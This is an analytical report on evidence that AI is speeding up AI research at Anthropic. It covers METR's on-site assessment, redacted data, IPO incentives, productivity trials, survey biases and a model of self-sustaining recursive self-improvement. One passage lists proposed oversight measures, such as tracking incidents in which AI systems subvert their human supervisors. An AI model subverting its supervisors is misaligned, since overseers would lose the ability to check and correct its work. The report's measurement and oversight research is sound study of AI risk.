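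Salvaggio describes a study that tested research ability without relying on code. AI agents were given the questions behind papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference but not yet published. The agents had to design and run their own studies, which the human researchers graded. They managed the engineering but did badly at the research, often continuing with approaches that had clearly failed. Claude's agents scored 97% on the safety problem, but that problem came with a numerical score, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. Open research questions rarely provide such feedback.

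### What the companies mean by RSI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, writes in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic's report is to some degree "a bait and switch". He argues that Anthropic warns of people losing control of self-improving AI but has shown only faster coding under human control.

The marketing objection is too strong if it is meant as a charge of deception. Favaro and Clark say plainly that AI hasn't reached the full autonomy their definition of RSI requires. They consider it more likely that AI will do most of the work while people keep choosing the direction. Marcus uses the term RSI for AI that is "a useful coding tool" and concludes that RSI has already arrived.

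His complaint fits later statements better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the phrase more loosely than his company did in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he defines RSI as using AI models to improve the next generation of models, which he says AI companies have done in mundane ways for years. He calls the autonomous version "full RSI". Anthropic achieved RSI long ago by his November definition, but still hasn't by the June one. OpenAI's "early signs" of RSI could refer to almost anything between the two.

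Amodei has a practical reason for the wider definition. He wants a law that sets a threshold somewhere between ordinary automation and full autonomy, which requires treating RSI as a matter of degree. But a loose definition also lets companies associate everyday coding tools with the prospect of an intelligence explosion. An investor or journalist who hears that RSI has begun learns very little unless they also know how much faster research has become.

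Some doubters' objections have nothing to do with marketing. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, responded to the June report by pointing to bottlenecks in data and compute.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

In May 2026, Anthropic promised to publish more detail about how AI had sped up its work, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It has partly kept that promise. The June report contained previously unpublished data, and in September the company released, along with its index, figures on how it oversees AI agents and divides its computing power. Anthropic also announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators from several organisations would get access to its systems and data.

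The public evidence still has large gaps. Favaro and Clark don't separate the code that served research from the code that went into products such as Claude Code. If most of the increase was in products, it may have helped sales far more than AI progress. Anthropic didn't answer Scientific American's questions about criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do. METR's public assessment in November also lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

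Salvaggio is somewhat suspicious of that explanation. But a company would have reason to be secretive whether or not the speed-up was real. It would want to keep competitors from learning a method that made research much faster, and it would also want to hide weak evidence. The redactions therefore make Anthropic's claims harder to check, but not less likely to be true.

Anthropic could publish some useful figures at little risk. One is how its researchers now divide their time. In the table above, AI has affected a researcher who spends 17% of the week coding very differently from one who spends 83%. Anthropic could also take samples of code from before and after 2025, remove every line the programs don't need in order to work, and compare what is left. This would show how much of the eightfold increase is padding, and the answer would be unlikely to help a competitor train a better model.

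### The share sale and the motive to exaggerate

Without such data, outsiders have to decide how far to trust the companies, which have a great deal of money at stake. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially for a share sale, and three days later it published its report on self-improvement, according to the Miami Herald. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic both warned about the speed of AI, released their most powerful models and filed to go public within about two weeks.

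Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on 19 November. In *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, Ingram (2026) calls this the largest initial share sale in history.

The link between RSI and the share price is also more direct than the timing suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines Anthropic's S-1 filing with the US securities regulator. He concludes that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. By his count, the company has about $131 billion in hand and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. It will therefore need enormous revenue or more money from investors, and it could raise that money more easily if investors believed that AI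 would soon speed up its own development.

The companies have a motive to exaggerate. The closeness of the dates is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a company that raises money this often publishes almost everything near some financial event. Anthropic had also promised in May, before the filing, to publish figures of this kind. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and the sensible response is to check the evidence, as it is when a drug company profits from a favourable trial of its own drug.

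Legal liability gives investors some protection against outright falsehood. Under US law, they can sue a company over a materially false statement in an S-1 even if it was an honest mistake, and the rule that shields listed companies' optimistic forecasts doesn't cover an initial public offering. But this strict liability applies only to the filing. For the report of 4 June or remarks in interviews, investors would usually have to prove an intent to deceive. Liability also restrains statements of fact more than statements of ambition, because a court can check a revenue figure more easily than it can judge a hope of closing the loop.

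The S-1 also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, since lawyers tend to list every risk that investors might later complain about. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't regard talk of catastrophe as its best argument to investors, which counts against the idea that the warnings are mainly a sales pitch.

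People with less to gain than the chief executives also believe that automated research is close. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Many of the signatories presumably own shares in their employers and so have a financial interest, but it would be strange for so many of them to ask for tools that could slow their own companies if they thought the acceleration was a story for investors.

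### Whether the training delay was costly

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. At the end of November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that this is a long time in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

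The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimates that the delay will make much less difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland gives a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one large training run but continued its other research. Both estimates could be right, because six weeks may matter a good deal to a company whose customers can switch to a competitor's newer model, even if the industry hardly slows down.

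Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout an intelligence explosion, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and it would be only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop and not just slow down, calls the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

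Investors didn't seem to think Anthropic was making a great sacrifice. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of better security. But a sceptic can fairly say that the delay did Anthropic little harm and brought it much favourable attention. Outsiders also have no way to check that the training run would otherwise have started in November.

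The delay is therefore modest evidence that Amodei believes what he says about the pace of AI, but not that he is right. The employees who told Anthropic that AI had quadrupled their output were presumably sincere too, but Favaro and Clark expected the true figure to be lower.

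## What outside measurements show about the speed-up

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to measuring whether AI speeds up research at a frontier company. Most other independent studies cover ordinary programmers. These studies' data are easier to check, but the work they cover is less like AI research.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including some data on unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on scores Anthropic had recorded.

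METR was fairly independent of Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, as the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did give it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and remove confidential information from the published text.

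METR doesn't seem to have set out to find a large effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR had not expected substantial acceleration. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of AI progress many forecasters use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

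The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate. It dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, because a model can help with research long before customers see it.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from how the index turns test results into points. Suppose one model solves 30 of 100 problems, the next solves 50 and a third solves 70. The size of the second step relative to the first depends on how much harder the last 20 problems were, which researchers have to estimate. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data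 about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks are also running out of tasks that the best models fail, which makes recent scores less reliable.

These results make the estimate of 1.9 look much less certain than its confidence interval suggests, and someone who prefers the broader comparison can reasonably use 1.4. But all the estimates are above one, so a sceptic can use them to argue that the acceleration is small, not that the index shows none.

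### A new pace or a single jump

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Such a jump could come from one unusually large or successful training run, so it would be weak evidence of how fast research was moving.

The unreleased models' scores kept climbing faster than the old trend, which rules out that explanation. They also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

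A jump combined with a smaller change of pace is still possible. In a pseudonymous comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. dprkay adds that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models. Their scores differ from the public versions' scores by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks' progress. If they are the same models, the graph contains fewer independent observations than it appears to, and it isn't enough to tell whether the pace changed by a factor of 1.6 or 1.9.

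A more serious objection is that the speed-up is real but AI did not cause it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this argument in a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, which were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by about the same factor a year later, perhaps because Anthropic was then getting the same benefit from the same kind of training.

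This explanation fits the public record well. Each company has sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not advancing four times as fast as it was before 2024. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so if agents had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect a second speed-up at OpenAI too.

METR's time horizons suggest that there may have been a small speed-up. Across all developers, the horizons were growing about 1.2 times as fast by November 2026 as in 2025. But METR changed its tasks in between, so the difference could easily come from that change.

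The shape of the trend should eventually help separate the two explanations. A new training method that raises the pace once would produce two straight lines with a bend between them. AI that helps more with each generation would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper, unless something offset the growing help. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration this way, comparing a straight line with several alternatives, including separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a single bend, and an exponential curve. But with only a year of data since Anthropic's trend changed, a bend and a gentle curve look much alike.

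### How much of it is due to AI

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, however, it judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true figure is 1.4, AI alone would make it about 1.3 times as fast.

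The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a reproducible calculation from data, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

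METR is more confident about what did not cause the acceleration. After seeing figures for the compute used in each stage of training, it rules out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic has trained with more compute every year, but if compute had quadrupled each year both before and after October 2025, it would have contributed about the same amount of progress in each period. Compute could have doubled the pace only if its growth rate had changed.

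That finding rules out one of the sceptics' simplest explanations, but Anthropic could still have found better algorithms because it had more chips for experiments. It rented a great deal of extra computing power in 2026. Any acceleration from more experimental compute would not be caused by AI, unless Anthropic got more out of that compute because agents wrote and ran the experiments.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life". The speed-up so far comes mainly from people working with AI. This fits what sceptics such as Lambert say about the present, but it also shows that progress can speed up considerably before AI can do research alone.

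### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A sceptic would most like to see this evidence. Estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, could show whether better methods or better data had raised the index.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, so someone who expects a shortage of experimental compute can't check whether METR properly considered that possibility.

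Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the details could help competitors. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should. It also recognised that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The hidden evidence is probably not conclusive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them. The public conclusion is therefore one team's informed judgement about one company, though it is better evidence than a company's press release because the team had seen much more than other outsiders.

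### When Anthropic claimed too little

METR has also reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's public risk reports, which argue that the company's models are safe enough to use. METR found that the reports erred towards understating how much AI speeds up research, the opposite of what one would expect if marketing explained everything Anthropic publishes.

METR's first review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found the survey weak because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked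 the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

METR accepted the report's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the main fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

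The second review, published on the same day as the November assessment, covered the August report, in which Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. But Anthropic added, as Benzinga reported, that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

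No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, not the progress it had observed.

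This counts against the simple form of the marketing objection, in which Anthropic always makes the speed-up look as large as possible, but it does not show that the company's figures are unbiased. A figure above two in a risk report brings extra obligations and awkward questions, so Anthropic had a reason to prefer a lower one. When it talks to investors, it may have a reason to prefer a higher one. A sceptic would therefore need to consider each document's purpose before judging which way its figures are likely to be biased.

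### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's doubts about staff surveys go back to a randomised trial it published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the programmers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

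The models tested in the trial are now long out of date, so it is more useful as evidence about self-reports than as evidence that AI does not help programmers, which is how it is often cited. Even after weeks of work, the programmers thought a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 80 with it, when it really took about 119. Their estimates were therefore too favourable by a factor of about 1.5.

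METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and the latest tools. This time AI seemed to help. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time. Neither saving was statistically distinguishable from zero.

METR thinks the true effect was larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. If she leaves those three out, the trial will show no effect. According to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part.

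Timing the work has also become difficult because programmers now often run several agents at once, and someone who supervises three tasks for an hour hasn't spent an hour on each. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss part of what AI does for a frontier company. It can show how much faster people finish tasks they would have done anyway. But AI also let the researcher who used to skip experiments test ideas that would otherwise have gone untested, and a trial with a fixed list of tasks can't count those extra tests. It also can't show whether faster programming leads to better models, because the researcher may still have to wait for chips.

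### Why self-reports run high

When researchers can't run a good trial, they often use surveys instead. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median reported increase in speed was 3 times, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

METR expected this gap. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a monitoring tool in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. She worked ten times as fast, but if the tool was worth only two hours of her time, she would not have built it without AI, and her net gain is one hour. The more people use AI for such work, the more their answers to a question about speed overstate the benefit.

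Questions about value have problems too, because respondents have to imagine what they would have achieved without AI, and few of them have worked that way recently. They notice when an agent writes a program in minutes, but may forget the time they spent explaining the task, waiting and correcting mistakes. The programmers in METR's first trial made this kind of error even though they had just done similar tasks without AI.

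METR was cautious about the size of the effect in its survey, partly because its own staff gave lower answers. Its staff may judge the effect better because they studied the first trial closely, or AI may help less with their work. If respondents were as wrong about their speed as the programmers in the first trial, the true speed-up would be about twofold instead of threefold. But there is no reason to expect the error to stay the same size as tools change.

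Self-reports are more useful for showing the direction of change. Answering the same question for each date, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If people always exaggerate by about the same factor, the rise from 1.3 to 2 is real even though both figures are too high. But respondents gave the 2025 estimate from memory a year later, which weakens the comparison.

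The most striking self-reports come from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, where employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who love using AI are probably more likely to vote in such a poll, and a few very high answers can raise an average much more than a median.

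Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the figure is less absurd than it sounds. AI capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute kept growing at the old rate, software progress would have to triple to double total progress. Tripling software progress with no extra experimental compute would take nine times as much labour, if labour and experimental compute matter equally to software progress and can replace each other moderately well.

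Cotra tries a range of assumptions and gets a speed-up in labour of between four and nine times. She then raises this to around ten, close to what Anthropic's staff reported, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If AI made progress only 1.4 times as fast, software progress would have to rise by a factor of 1.8, and labour by a factor of about 3.2 before any allowance for harder ideas. The result therefore matches the Slack polls only if METR's main estimate is right, so the match can't be used to confirm that estimate.

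The calculation shows that individual researchers can speed up a lot while the company speeds up only modestly. Researchers who say they work many times faster may be exaggerating, but the fact that Anthropic's models have not improved twelve times as fast isn't enough to show that they are.

### More code than finished software

Studies of ordinary software companies count what programmers produce instead of relying on self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

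Critics often assume that AI merely produces more bad code. The second result makes this less likely, at least for faults serious enough for someone to undo the change, because output doubled without more reversals. But the firm had told its developers to double their output, and they could meet that target by splitting one change into two or by making changes of little use, which people have little reason to reverse if they are harmless.

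A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Much of the additional code evidently never became a new product or version, and downloads did not rise in proportion to releases.

This study makes Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code look less impressive. If code turned into useful research at Anthropic at the same rate as it turned into releases in the study, eight times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as much research. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the highest of the study's estimates for coding and a research company works differently from a software firm. The result is well below the figure obtained by assuming that each new line of code is as good as an old one. Kwa, a METR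 researcher, made that assumption and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, but others at METR disagree with him.

For a frontier company, the equivalent of a software release is a more capable model. METR's assessment therefore avoids the main weakness of counting code, because the AECI measures the results of research rather than the amount of activity. If Anthropic had produced eight times as much code but the extra code was useless, its models would not have improved any faster. The assessment could still be misleading if the benchmarks reward skills that matter little in real work, or if something other than AI improved the models.

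The study of releases also suggests that a large gain in coding may bring software companies only a small gain in sales if design, testing or demand limits them. Acceleration inside AI companies could therefore continue for some time before the economic feedback catches up.

### Better ways to measure it

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that capability benchmarks, the main source of data so far, may not reflect how much research AI has automated. They propose that companies and outside organisations track several other measures, with government support.

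One outside measure of the speed-up is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. If AI is replacing researchers, a company should spend more on running AI relative to salaries. These figures would be hard to inflate because companies already have to account for their spending. But the share could also rise because chips had become more expensive, so interpreting it would require data on prices and on how much of the compute ran AI researchers instead of experiments.

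Chan and colleagues also recommend recording how researchers divide their time. If AI has taken over coding, researchers should either spend less of the week on it and more on choosing and interpreting experiments, or produce far more code in the same time. People can also report what they did yesterday more accurately than they can estimate how much they would have achieved without AI. But time records don't show whether the research got better, so they would have to accompany some measure of results.

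Other proposed measures concern oversight, such as incidents in which AI systems subvert their human supervisors. These would show whether people could still check the work as AI did more of it, but not how fast research is moving.

AI companies have recently offered another measure, the trend in their models' pretraining loss. OpenAI published its trend in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's in reply. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so on its own it would miss much of the recent progress. Together with the AECI, it could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If Anthropic's loss kept falling at the old rate while its index score rose twice as fast, the gain must have come mostly after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, calls loss an excellent research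 tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

None of these measures alone would establish that AI caused an improvement. Random assignment could, even at a company where nobody will work without AI. When a new model is ready, the company could give it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams at once and to the rest a few weeks later. The teams that waited would still have the previous model, so they would have little reason to refuse. The comparison would show how much each new model adds, but not how much AI helps in total. It would also require a measure of research that responds within weeks.

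Outsiders would also need to be able to check the figures, which Anthropic has said it will allow. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR was due to check how compute was split between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion.

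## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself

AI could double the pace of progress at a company and still be too weak to sustain that pace by itself. Anthropic has been hiring staff and renting chips while using Claude for more of its research, and progress might slow if it stopped adding staff and chips. That would depend on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research to make up for the extra research the next improvement needs.

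### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort (R), and leave out the slower feedback through AI companies' revenue. If C is AI capability and A is algorithmic efficiency, progress sustains its own acceleration when

(g_A / g_R) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

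The first factor is returns to research, a ratio of growth rates. The term ε(R,C) is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%, and ε(C,A) is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

If returns to research are one, research effort must double for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency to take the same time as the last. The loop sustains itself only if the better models supply all of that extra effort, without new staff or chips.

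### Fifteen per cent per point

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, each doubling of training compute was associated with about 4.5 more ECI points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, which makes ε(C,A) about 6.5 on their scale.

One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year. Staff at frontier companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. If research effort grew at the same rate, efficiency has grown as fast as effort, so returns to research are one.

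The condition then holds if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, but the next doubling requires a 100% increase.

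Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. They think a fourfold uplift is very likely too high, which supports their conclusion, but the conclusion also depends on the estimate of returns, which is just as uncertain. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

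The next table applies the formula to other published estimates of algorithmic progress, with research effort still tripling every year. Only the row for threefold progress is Cunningham and colleagues' own calibration.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 19 times |
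| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 12 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 9 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's estimate for all of model training, including the stages after pretraining. If he is right, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported fourfold uplift is enough for the loop to sustain itself. If the true uplift is only twofold, each point adds about 4%, and the loop is too weak in every row. The answer therefore depends on two numbers that outsiders know only within a factor of two or three.

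The two growth rates also have to cover the same period. If algorithms have recently improved tenfold a year because research effort has also grown tenfold a year, returns to that effort are still one and the threshold stays at 15%. Effort may well have grown more than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

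The figure of 6.5 could also be too high. It comes from models trained with increasing amounts of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, C = min(A,T) × T, where T is training compute. In this case, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, after which capability can't rise without more chips. In a milder case, where half of each efficiency gain depends on larger runs, ε(C,A) would be 3.25 for a company with a fixed stock of chips, and the threshold would double to 31%.

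### Naam's case for a weak loop

Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, uses the same model in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) but concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

A shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that each ECI point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. The formula gives figures this low once it accounts for the contribution of chips. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in their own output, but research also needs experiments, which require chips, so total effort rises by less. If labour has a weight of one-third, as OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests, quadrupling labour raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per ECI point. A twofold uplift gives 1.4% per point.

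Another estimate of the same quantity uses companies' budgets. Older work by Epoch AI implies that raising a model's capability by one ECI point is equivalent to running roughly 15–30% more copies of it. If running AI researchers takes a tenth of a company's research spending, each point adds a tenth of that 15–30%, or 1.5–3%, to research effort, which happens to match Naam's range exactly.

But nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and it is changing fast. A share that has just grown 100-fold can't have been above 1% at the start. If AI researchers accounted for half of all research spending, each ECI point would add between 7.5% and 15% to research effort, and the upper figure is almost exactly the threshold. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak today could therefore become strong enough without any change in how good the models are per point, if companies found it worthwhile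 to spend that much on them.

Naam also has evidence that doesn't depend on the model, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. In September, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, is the main reason to doubt that last point.

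The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' condition already accounts for this difficulty, and a loop can overcome it if capable models add enough research effort.

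In November, Naam compared the time horizons expected from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current pace of doubling, those gaps amount to about a year and a half of progress. Naam thinks the gaps are widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would imply.

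If benchmark scores are rising much faster than models' usefulness in real research, each ECI point adds little to research effort, which supports Naam. But METR found that most of AI's help at Anthropic came through people working with it. An engineer who hands AI twenty short tasks a day can get much more done even if no agent could handle a week's work alone. Short time horizons on real work are therefore better evidence that full automation is some way off than that AI adds little to research now.

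### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, by contrast, starts from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Her argument builds on a roughly tenfold speed-up of individual researchers, which she infers from METR's estimate. She means that it is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten working days for each calendar day, not that each researcher has a team of ten, since teams lose time to coordination. She expects the speed-up to grow as the models improve, which would make the models improve sooner.

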